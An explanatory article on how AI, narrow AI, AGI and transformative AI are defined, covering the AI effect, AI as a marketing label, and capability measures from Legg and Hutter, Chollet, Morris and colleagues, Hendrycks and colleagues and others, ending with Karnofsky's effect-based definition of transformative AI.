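# Defining advanced AI and telling it apart from everyday embedded tools

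## What do people mean by AI, narrow AI and advanced AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a field of computer science about seventy years old, and the term also refers to the products that have come out of it. These products vary widely. A phone keyboard suggests the next word. A public chatbot such as ChatGPT answers questions on almost any subject, drafts letters and writes computer code. Agents are AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks, using other software as tools. The strongest agents do programming and research work with little supervision, and their developers offer some of them only to selected users.

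People use the word "AI" for all three. Most would call the agents "advanced AI" but not the keyboard. Their reasons differ, though, and the chatbot counts as advanced under some of those reasons but not others. Whether a claim like "most people already use AI" is true also depends on the definition. It is probably true if the keyboard counts as AI and plainly false if only the agents do.

### By task, by technique, by breadth

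The oldest kind of definition describes AI by task, as the effort to make machines do things that normally require human intelligence. The term first appeared in the computer scientist John McCarthy's 1955 proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College, and the proposal takes this approach. AI Myths' *The term AI has a clear meaning*, a web page that disputes the claim in its title, quotes the proposal's aims, which include having machines "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans". Because of the word "now", the definition shifts each time machines master a problem and fewer remain reserved for humans. AI Myths points out that a cheap calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and that hardly anyone would call it AI.

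Defining AI by technique gives a steadier boundary. Today the technique is usually machine learning, in which an algorithm derives rules from a large body of data. In the older approach, programmers write the rules by hand. AI Myths dates the present boom to 2012, when a team under Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest with a neural network. It credits machine learning with large gains in translation, voice recognition and predictive text (the keyboard's suggestions). *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition from the philosopher Luciano Floridi that requires an AI system to "learn from data", among other things.

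A strict learning test gives a steady definition, but it would exclude much of what AI researchers did in the field's first decades. It would also exclude early decision-support software, which Wood and colleagues note dates back to the 1970s and ran on elaborate decision trees that people built by hand. Nor does the test do much to separate advanced AI from everyday embedded tools, since the keyboard, the chatbot and the agents can all rest on machine learning. Looser definitions include too much. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook is a standard one, describe AI as building agents that "do the right thing", given an objective. Wood and colleagues object that a toaster does the right thing when it toasts bread.

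Narrow and general AI differ in breadth. A narrow system is built for a single task or a small family of tasks. General AI can do or learn a wide range of cognitive tasks, usually judged against human ability. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes definitions that require a system to perform any intellectual task a person can from those that require it to be able to learn any such task.

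Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, treats breadth and skill, which are easy to confuse, as two dimensions. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Large language models, the basis of today's chatbots, are systems that assign probabilities to the next word or word fragment. Generality also comes in degrees, so somebody has to choose the threshold that separates narrow systems from general ones.

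"Embedded" describes how AI reaches people. An embedded feature is an AI function inside a product that people use mainly for another purpose. Embedded features are often narrow, like a phone keyboard's suggestions, but a general system can be embedded too. For example, a word processor can contain a button that sends text to the same general model that runs a public chatbot.

### The AI effect

Once a machine can do something, people tend to stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence, or stop calling the machine AI. This tendency, which moves the boundary of the task definition, is called the AI effect. People usually illustrate it with two sayings, both of which have a more complicated history than those who quote them suggest.

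The first comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* gave it as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler, in *CV: Adages and Coinages*, dates the remark to about 1970 and corrects the wording to "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was talking about people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who therefore conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do isn't intelligence. Hofstadter's version is instead about the label of a research field, which moves on to the next unsolved problem.

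People usually attribute the second saying, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", to McCarthy. O'Toole (2024), in *Quote: As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore*, traced that attribution back only to October 2011, after McCarthy's death. Three well-known books on AI base it on a 2012 column, Vardi's *Artificial Intelligence: Past and Future*. McCarthy may well have said it, but there is little evidence for the exact words. O'Toole also found much older versions of the idea: one from 1971, which Donald Michie credited to Bertram Raphael, and several anonymous ones from the 1980s, such as "If it works, it isn't AI".

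There are real cases behind the jokes. Early AI researchers worked on programs for symbolic mathematics, which factor polynomials and solve integrals. O'Toole writes that they made such good progress that the subject left AI and became part of algorithm design. A more famous example is chess, where IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. McCarthy, who supposedly complained about the AI effect, contributed to it in this case. Vardi records that he was disappointed that the machine won by sheer computing power, without an expert's deep understanding of the game.

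McCarthy's reaction also suggests that the effect is more than vanity. Before 1997, it was reasonable to guess that any machine able to beat the world champion would need abilities useful well beyond chess. Deep Blue showed that it would not, so dropping chess as a test of general intelligence corrected a mistaken guess. This defence works for narrow systems but weakens when one system passes many unrelated tests, because people can no longer reply that it can only do one thing. Wright (2026), in *NYU Mathematician Embroiled in AI Controversy Says the Machines Have Won*, lists chess, Go and poetry as things people once thought beyond machines and wonders whether mathematics has gone the same way. Different specialist machines won at chess and Go, but one language model can produce both poems and mathematical proofs.

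There may now also be pressure to erase the boundary between machine and human. According to Musser, the field used to redraw that boundary after each advance to keep the two apart, but the leading AI companies are now trying to remove it.

### Ordinary software with an AI label

People tend to stop calling technology "AI" once it works, but they also use the term for things that barely qualify. Wood and colleagues complain that people now apply it to virtually any system that uses algorithms or automates a complex task. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) goes further, reporting several authors' view that "artificial intelligence" has historically been, above all, a marketing term.

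A product advertised as "advanced" AI may use techniques that are not especially advanced. AI Myths gives the example of Predictim, a company that offered parents "advanced artificial intelligence" to screen babysitters. Its software scanned candidates' social media posts and pictures and produced risk scores for things like drug abuse, bullying and "attitude". The language-processing tools behind the scores could not reliably detect irony or context, and tools of that kind have a record of wrongly flagging posts by African Americans. A public backlash helped close the company. AI Myths suggests replacing "AI" in an advertisement with "machine learning" or "a computer program" to see whether the sentence still sounds impressive.

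In *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the programmer and blogger Simon Willison recalled that five or ten years earlier, people in industry tended to avoid the term "AI" and say "machine learning" or "deep learning" instead. They changed their habits when chatbots arrived that felt a little closer to science fiction. Use of the label therefore seems to depend partly on its commercial value, and whether a product carries the label seems to be weak evidence of what the product can do. Many people, for example, type on a predictive keyboard every day without thinking of it as AI.

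### One word or several?

In *AI Snake Oil*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) illustrate the confusion over the term "AI" by imagining a world where "vehicle" is the only word for cars, bicycles and spacecraft. People there argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. When rocket engineers make a breakthrough, the news reports that vehicles have become faster, and customers call their car dealers to ask for the new models.

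Narayanan and Kapoor say that ChatGPT and the software banks use to assess loan applicants have almost nothing in common in how they work, who uses them and how they fail. They call the first generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, and the second predictive AI, which forecasts what will happen to people or what they will do. Despite its name, predictive text on a keyboard belongs with generative AI, if with either. They think generative AI is immature but making real progress, and that predictive AI is often useless. In one of their examples, an insurer stopped paying for an 85-year-old American's care because a program had estimated that she would be ready to leave in seventeen days. On the seventeenth day she was still in severe pain and could not push a walker. In an interview with Princeton Engineering, they added that predictive AI is the kind widely used for such decisions,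 mostly out of sight. A technology can therefore matter a great deal to people's lives without being advanced in any of the senses above.

The comparison to a bicycle and a truck fits the bank and the chatbot better than it fits the keyboard and the chatbot. A bicycle and a truck are different machines, but predictive text and chatbots both work by predicting words. One general model can also do the jobs of many separate programs, as if a single vehicle could be both a bicycle and a truck. For these cases, one has to say what people can do with the machine as well as name it.

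Wood and colleagues conclude that debates should avoid the word "AI" as far as possible and name the system instead. Their case study is the military. Clearview AI's facial recognition relies on billions of photographs that the company scraped from the internet, which raises questions about whether the scraping was legal and how reliable the matches are. Those questions have little bearing on software that plans supply routes, so saying that one is "against military AI" leaves the objection unclear.

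Willison (2024), in *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence*, defends using the broad term. The post replaced one from two days earlier and apologised for that post's claim that objections to the term were unhelpful. Willison agrees that there are many good arguments against "artificial intelligence" and has felt uncomfortable with it too, but considers it established and would rather explain what the systems can do and how they work than persuade people to call them something else. "Large language model" is more accurate, but most readers do not know the term. Willison presents using "artificial intelligence" as a personal choice, and says that the mistake in the first post was to imply that others should make the same choice.

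The two positions are closer than they look. Wood and colleagues address researchers, developers and policymakers, whose claims about particular systems become inaccurate when applied to others. Willison writes for a general public that will keep saying "AI" whatever anyone recommends. A writer can use "AI" for the subject as a whole and still name the system whenever a claim depends on it.

### The coining of "artificial general intelligence"

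The term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, was one attempt to fix the vocabulary, and it succeeded, at least for a while. Its earliest known use is in a paper about future weapons, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). The paper used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take over from human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". The systems did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace people at running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

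The term spread by another route. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The book appeared in 2005, and Goertzel heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea, but philosophers used that term for a thesis about whether machines have minds, and its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly dismissive of a program like Deep Blue. Kurzweil used "narrow AI" as the opposite instead, and it is the only one of his two terms that survived.

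In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the term "artificial general intelligence" caught on among researchers who thought their colleagues were too busy with single tasks such as games and had lost sight of the original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took the term as "a pejorative" that divided the field into people doing serious work and everyone else. She also points out that many of the narrow projects later helped advance the field.

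Since then the meaning has drifted. In October 2026 KQED's *Tech Writer Kevin Roose on the Trillion-Dollar Sprint* introduced a radio programme by distinguishing "AI", which gives task-specific responses such as finding a recipe or summarising a contract, from AGI, which drafts the contract autonomously and drives the car. This separates answering from acting, but in the 2002 sense a system that can handle both recipes and contracts is already some way beyond narrow AI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave no particular definition when he announced in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived".

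### Capability, effect, and who holds the system

Gubrud's old definition combines two ideas that later writers often separate. It includes reasoning with general knowledge, which is a capability, and taking over the work of mines and armies, which would be an effect on the world. Capability definitions are based on what a system can do or learn, even if nobody uses it, while effect definitions are based on what AI changes in work, the economy or society. AI that meets a high standard for effects is usually called "transformative AI". Definitions of AGI can emphasize either capability or effects. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) groups them by whether they emphasize adaptability, likeness to human cognition or economic value, and the last group is close to effect definitions.

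"Advanced AI" is a looser term than any of these. It covers AI well beyond ordinary software features, but different writers define it by how general a system is, what effects it has, or how it ranks among current models. A system can meet one definition but not another. For example, a very capable agent that its developer has not yet released may have had almost no effect. Rankings also change, so a model at the top this year may be unremarkable the next.

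None of these definitions determines who has the technology. Using AI means using any AI at all, so a person who accepts a suggestion from a phone keyboard is using it. Access means being able to use the strongest systems, which a person who uses a public chatbot every day may still lack. Control means having the power to decide how developers train those systems and who they release them to, which a subscription does not provide.

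## How is general AI defined by what a system can do?

Defining general AI by capability requires specifying which tasks count and how well a system must do them. Some researchers count every environment a computer could simulate and set no pass mark. Others use tests written for people and set the pass mark at the level of an educated adult. Still others give little weight to what a system can already do and focus on how quickly it learns something new.

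### A score over all possible environments

The most abstract proposal came from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" a few years earlier. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) informally defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then turns that definition into a formula.

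In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. Almost any game or job fits this pattern. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins the best strategy is always to guess one. A cleverer agent also keeps count, in case the coins turn out to be biased. The formula adds up how well an agent does in all such environments:

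Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent. The formula treats it as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far, and ignores how it works inside.
- μ is one environment, with its own observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
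- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
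- Υ(π) is the agent's score, its "universal intelligence".

Simple environments count for more because there are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight, and because Occam's razor favors the simplest explanation that fits. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests already rely on Occam's razor. When asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

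Suppose there were only two environments. One rewards the agent for pressing a different button from the one it pressed last time, and a 3-bit program describes it. The other is chess, which takes 10 bits. (Real descriptions would be far longer.) The weights are then 1/8 and 1/1,024. A chess computer that earns the full reward at chess and nothing from the buttons scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A modest learning program that earns 0.8 from the buttons but only 0.1 at chess scores 0.8/8 + 0.1/1,024, or about 0.1, which is about a hundred times higher than the chess computer's score.

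Legg and Hutter wanted this result. They reason that Deep Blue would score very low, below a basic program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards after each observation. That program can pick up simple patterns almost anywhere, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

However, nobody can compute the score. Determining an environment's complexity requires finding the shortest program that describes it, and so ruling out every shorter program. Some of those will run for a very long time, and no general method can tell whether such a program will eventually stop with the right answer or run forever. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) cites this difficulty, known as the halting problem, as the reason the measure is incomputable.

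Legg and Hutter accept this but reply that a definition is not a test. They draw a comparison with randomness, which mathematicians define as the absence of any significant regularity in a sequence, even though nobody can check for every possible regularity. If mathematicians had defined it by a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. In practice, one could generate environments at random, test the agent in each and weight the results. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) was an attempt to make the measure usable on real agents.

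A more serious problem is that complexity depends on the "reference machine", in effect the programming language used to write the descriptions. Suppose a language has chess built in as a 1-bit command but needs 10 bits to describe the button game. The chess computer now scores 0.5 and the learning program about 0.05, which reverses their ranking although neither system has changed. Legg and Hutter knew this could happen but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the reference machine was simple. Eight years later, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter, who had helped devise the measure, concluded that intelligence in this sense is "entirely subjective".

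Even with a sensible reference machine, the weights favour very simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises the objection that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits determine almost the whole score. In ordinary text, 100 bits is about twelve letters. Describing any human job presumably takes far more than 100 bits, so doing the job well would barely change a system's score.

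The measure also has no threshold at which a system becomes generally intelligent. Its upper limit is set by AIXI, a theoretical agent that cannot be built because it is incomputable. Legg and Hutter are unsure where people would fall on the scale. Because much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information, they wonder whether some learning algorithms might score about as well. The formula therefore defines breadth precisely, but we cannot use it to tell whether a machine has caught up with people.

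### Learning efficiency instead of skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, keeps the interest in breadth but drops the attempt at a universal scale. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over some range of tasks. This accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how different the new situations were from the old ones.

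High skill at a task is not enough to make a system general AI, because it also matters how the system acquired that skill. People have to learn chess, so playing it well is a sign of a wider ability to learn. Deep Blue showed that this does not hold for machines. Developers can give a machine skill without that wider ability, either by writing their own knowledge into the program, in which case the skill reflects their intelligence, or by supplying enormous amounts of training data.

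Chollet illustrates the use of data with a lookup table that pairs situations with suitable responses. For a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and copies its response. With unlimited data, the program could master any video game, yet it would have almost no ability to handle anything that differed much from its stored examples.

OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, was a less extreme case. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found, within days, reliable ways to win. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

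In Chollet's formula, each task contributes roughly this amount:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The overall score is an average over tasks, weighted by how much one values each. "Priors" are the share of the solution that the system contained before training. "Experience" is the relevant information in training that was new to the system. "Generalisation difficulty" is how far the behaviour the system needs in the test differs from the simplest behaviour that would have worked in training.

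A small example from the paper shows that generalisation is difficult because handling unexpected cases can require information that looked useless during training. A program learns that the number −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but this rule mislabels a new number, −0.1, whose label is "true". A longer program that kept both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right.

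The formula can give different scores to two systems that reach the same skill on a task. Suppose the task has a difficulty of 0.5 and both systems start with a fifth of the solution built in, so their priors are 0.2. One needs 0.3 units of experience and the other 0.8. Leaving out skill, since it is equal, they score 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1 and 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. By this measure, the slower learner is half as intelligent on this task. If developers build in nearly the whole solution, the system has little left to generalise and its score falls towards zero.

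The definition has no fixed threshold either. Chollet regards general intelligence as a matter of degree, always relative to a range of tasks, and thinks that for AI this should be the range that people can learn. Human minds are specialised too. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points, but at finding the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. A fair comparison would use tasks that both people and machines can learn, and measure which of them needs less experience to reach a given level of skill.

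In practice, that comparison is hard to make. The full formula relies on the same kind of complexity as Legg and Hutter's, so nobody can compute it exactly. Chollet also grants that it would generally be impractical to measure everything a system knows in advance, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. This is difficult to apply to a language model that has learned from a large part of the internet. Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is designed to limit the problem. Its coloured-grid puzzles depend only on basic notions such as objects, contact and small numbers, and each comes with about three worked examples.

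Efficiency may also not be what people mean by intelligence. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to efficiency, but accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence. Legg and Hutter had earlier argued against including resource limits in the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they wrote, its smaller brain would not lead anyone to call it more intelligent than the human. Their example concerns computing resources, though, while Chollet's formula concerns information. Legg and Hutter's own measure favors fast learning to some extent, because an agent that learns slowly misses out on rewards.

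For many purposes, users have no reason to care how a system acquired its skill. Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure when people want only the specified task done. His definition therefore matters more the more often people need AI to do things its developers did not foresee.

### Levels of performance and grades of generality

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), again including Legg, returned to measuring what systems can do, but used two dimensions, performance and generality, instead of a single score. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) likens the scheme to the standard levels of driving automation.

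*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the levels of performance, which start at Level 0 for software that is not AI. Level 1, "Emerging", is equivalent to an unskilled person. The next three levels are set by percentiles of skilled adults: "Competent" is the 50th, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th. At Level 5, "Superhuman", a system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, is at the Virtuoso level but is narrow. To count as general, a system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

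With this grid, the question "Is it AGI?" no longer needs a yes-or-no answer. Researchers can call a system an emerging AGI but not yet a competent one, and be fairly specific about the difference. This requires a great deal of measurement. To place a system at the 90th percentile "across most tasks", they need to agree on a list of tasks and know how skilled adults perform on each one.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object mainly to the other dimension, generality. They call the taxonomy a valuable starting point but argue that generality comes in degrees, and that classifying a system as either narrow or general gives too little information about its likely impact. The objection seems right even by the original scheme's standards. Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which can be wider or narrower, but the two columns of their grid don't record how wide it is. *Towards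 Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) partly remedies this by adding a third column, "broad", between narrow and general.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel go further and propose five grades, above a zero grade for systems that cannot perform a task in any domain:

- G.1: mastery of one specific task, such as a single game, with no transfer even to closely related ones.
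- G.2: mastery of a set of closely related tasks, such as board games.
- G.3: success in several domains that call on different abilities, for example language, logic and creativity.
- G.4: success in the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

AlphaGo is rated G.1, while Waymo's self-driving car is rated G.2 because driving combines several related tasks. ChatGPT-3.5, an early version of the public chatbot, is rated G.3, as is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that could also operate a computer.

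Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AI systems on generality, autonomy, the complexity of their goals, and "efficacy", meaning how directly they can affect their surroundings. Waymo's car ranks below ChatGPT-3.5 on generality but above it on the other three. A more general system is therefore not necessarily more advanced in every respect. Nor is it necessarily more dangerous, since a car with narrow abilities can still kill someone if it makes a mistake.

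The grades depend on counting domains, and there is no agreed way to do that. "Translation" and "giving advice" could be two domains or two parts of one. The standard for success is also loose. ChatGPT-3.5 reached G.3 even though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say people had to check its output for accuracy. The grid of Morris and colleagues measures quality more strictly but range more crudely, so it would make sense to use the grades and the grid together.

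Two later accounts disagree about where the grid put the chatbots of its day. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that AI systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI", while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) classes them as "Competent" narrow AI. A chatbot that was good at some tasks and unreliable at the rest could plausibly go in either column, which supports the case for finer grades.

### Ten domains and one total

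In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. To give AI systems a numerical score, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists developed from the results of many mental tests. They take ten broad domains from the theory, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adapt human tests for each one. Each domain is worth 10% of the total, so a system that matches an educated adult in all ten scores 100%.

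GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the scores reflect progress over those two years, not the abilities of current systems. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the models as strong in domains that depend on knowledge but critically weak in others, above all in storing new long-term memories.

A total can hide that kind of weakness. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in long-term memory storage would score 90%, as would one that reached nine-tenths of the adult standard in every domain. The first could answer hard questions brilliantly but would forget each day what it had learned the day before, which would rule it out of most jobs that people learn by doing. The second would make a slightly below-par colleague. Adding up the domains assumes that strength in one can make up for weakness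 in another, which is often false for abilities that most tasks need at the same time.

The problem is worse for machines than for people. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a fairly high total usually means that no single ability is missing altogether. Chollet's argument about chess implies that one can't assume this of a system that acquired its skills in another way. Legg and Hutter had a similar worry in 2007 about giving intelligence tests to computers. A program could combine separate tricks for number series, shapes and analogies, get a respectable score and be almost useless for anything else.

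A system can reach 100% only by matching the adult in every domain, so a total of 100% means there are no gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues also report the gaps openly. But the scores in between, which are the ones people quote, can mislead. A rise from 57% to 90% would sound like most of the remaining distance to AGI, even if the missing 10% mattered most.

An alternative is to set a minimum for each ability. In *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), a system reaches a level only if it passes a threshold in every family of abilities, and its score for a family is its worst result on any set of tests in that family. Under this rule, the system without long-term memory would fail at every level that required some. But the rule can be too harsh. A single badly designed test could keep a system from reaching a level, and a blind person would fail a requirement for visual perception despite having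 general intelligence.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-authored by Legg, also lists ten abilities, but reports a system's results as a profile instead of combining them. Eight of the abilities are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of the basic ones. The paper suggests that a system with a significant weakness in even one of the ten will probably be unable to do some real tasks that most people can do.

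Burnell and colleagues would have testers give the system a range of tasks for each of ten abilities, using private questions so that it can't have seen the answers. The testers would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, then plot where the system falls among those people on each ability. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations. One at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

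Whether a system counts as "human-level" depends on which people it is compared with. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that the term has no clear meaning, since people differ in education, culture and the tools they have. Burnell and colleagues address this by specifying their sample, but a different sample would give a different result. For example, the median adult with a secondary education has probably never drafted a contract, while the median skilled adult, the standard for a "Competent" system in the grid of Morris and colleagues, is presumably someone who drafts contracts for a living. A system could match the median of the first group at this task and still be far below the median of the second.

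As of March 2026 the framework was still a plan, and its profiles were of imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They also recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, but admit that the same model will then seem more intelligent with better software around it, much as a person might with a calculator. Likewise, in the memory example, if a model keeps good notes and reads them every morning, it is not obvious whether it has overcome its weakness or only worked around it.

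Legg also uses the term "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do. This threshold is relatively modest, because the agent would not have to match the best human scientists or composers. The profile that is above the median on all ten abilities comes close to a test for it. The word "minimal" is a little misleading, because the agent must be able to do everything that people can typically do. A system could prove difficult theorems and still fall short because it made mistakes that few adults would make.

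### Should AI be general at all?

All of these definitions treat breadth as the goal, or at least as the thing to measure. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a 2026 paper co-written by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, rejects that goal. It argues that the field should aim instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence," meaning AI that can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't.

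They first argue that human intelligence is not general. People are very good at what they evolved to do, such as seeing and moving, and feel general only because they don't notice what they cannot do. Magnus Carlsen, often regarded as the greatest chess player ever, plays poorly compared with a program that is not especially hard to write. They conclude that a definition based on matching human abilities does not really describe generality and also sets the target too low.

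Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that the brain is general because it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his co-authors reply that real brains, with limited time, memory and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true. The two sides disagree about whether "general" should describe what a mind could do with unlimited resources or with the resources it has.

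LeCun and his co-authors also reject definitions that demand success at everything. They rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method is best for every problem. The theorem supports their case less than they suggest because, as Chollet explains, it is about an average over all possible problems, counted equally, and the problems that arise in our universe are far from an even sample of those. Legg and Hutter do not count environments equally either. A simpler argument does hold. With a fixed amount of computing power, a system that concentrates on a few tasks can usually do them better than one that covers many. That is a good reason to build specialised systems, but it doesn't show that a broad system is impossible, or that it could not be good enough at most things.

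Their strongest point is that a definition based on adaptation has a natural measure, which is how quickly a system learns a new task. Definitions based on performing tasks need an ever-growing list of tasks to check, a complaint they make about definitions based on economically valuable work. Their position on measurement is close to Chollet's, although they criticise him for calling human intelligence "general" in only a limited sense, which they consider a contradiction.

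But their own proposal also needs a list of tasks. Someone has to decide which tasks are "important", and confirming that a system can exceed people at all of them would require testing it on a great many. Speed of learning also means little without knowing what the system had already learned, which is the problem of priors again. Majumdar's argument applies to their proposal too. He shows mathematically that every notion of generality depends on the choice of tasks, so any claim about generality has to specify the tasks, how often each comes up, how success is measured and what resources are allowed. He also shows that a very small change in the mix of tasks can be enough to stop a system from counting as general.

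The disagreement is partly about words. A system that could learn to beat people at anything important would be general in the ordinary sense, and most people would call it AGI. The remaining difference is that definitions based on performance count the skills a system already has, including those its developers gave it through training data, while definitions based on adaptation count what it could learn.

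| Definition | Yardstick | Threshold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: universal intelligence | Expected reward in all computable environments, with simple ones counting most | None | Nobody can compute it, and rankings depend on the reference machine |
| Chollet: skill-acquisition efficiency | Skill gained relative to prior knowledge and experience | None fixed; comparison with people on tasks that both can learn | Prior knowledge is very hard to quantify |
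| Morris and colleagues: levels of AGI | Percentile among skilled adults, on narrow or general tasks | Five levels, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman" | Only two categories of scope |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: grades of generality | Range of task domains | Five grades, up to all human cognitive tasks | No agreed way to count domains |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: ten-domain score | Tests of ten equally weighted human abilities | 100%, a well-educated adult | The total can hide a crippling gap |
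| Burnell and colleagues: cognitive profile | Ten abilities, compared with adults who finished secondary school | No single one; the median or 99th percentile on all ten are reference points | Good tests are missing for several abilities |
| Legg: minimal AGI | Cognitive tasks that people can typically do | Typical human ability across all of them | "Typically" is vague |
| *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* | Speed of learning new tasks | Able to learn to exceed people at anything important | No list of what is important, and no required speed |

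## How is transformative AI defined by its effects?

Effect definitions describe AI by how it changes the world and leave open what kind of machine causes the change. The best-known one comes from Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 was head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Open Philanthropy was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. It chose causes partly by how many people they affect and how deeply, and Karnofsky wanted a term for AI that would score extremely high on that measure, whatever its abilities.

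*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The agricultural revolution turned hunter-gatherers into large settled societies, and the industrial revolution brought factories and the economic growth that has continued since. This is a far higher standard than people usually mean when they call a technology transformative. Open Philanthropy later published a note to make that clear, since others use phrases like "4th industrial revolution" for something that may be much smaller.

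### Karnofsky's detailed definition

A comparison with the industrial revolution leaves a lot to individual judgement, so Karnofsky added a more specific definition. AI counts as transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a revolution.
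- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned over half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the main driver of such a revolution, for example as a very advanced form of surveillance or autonomous weaponry.

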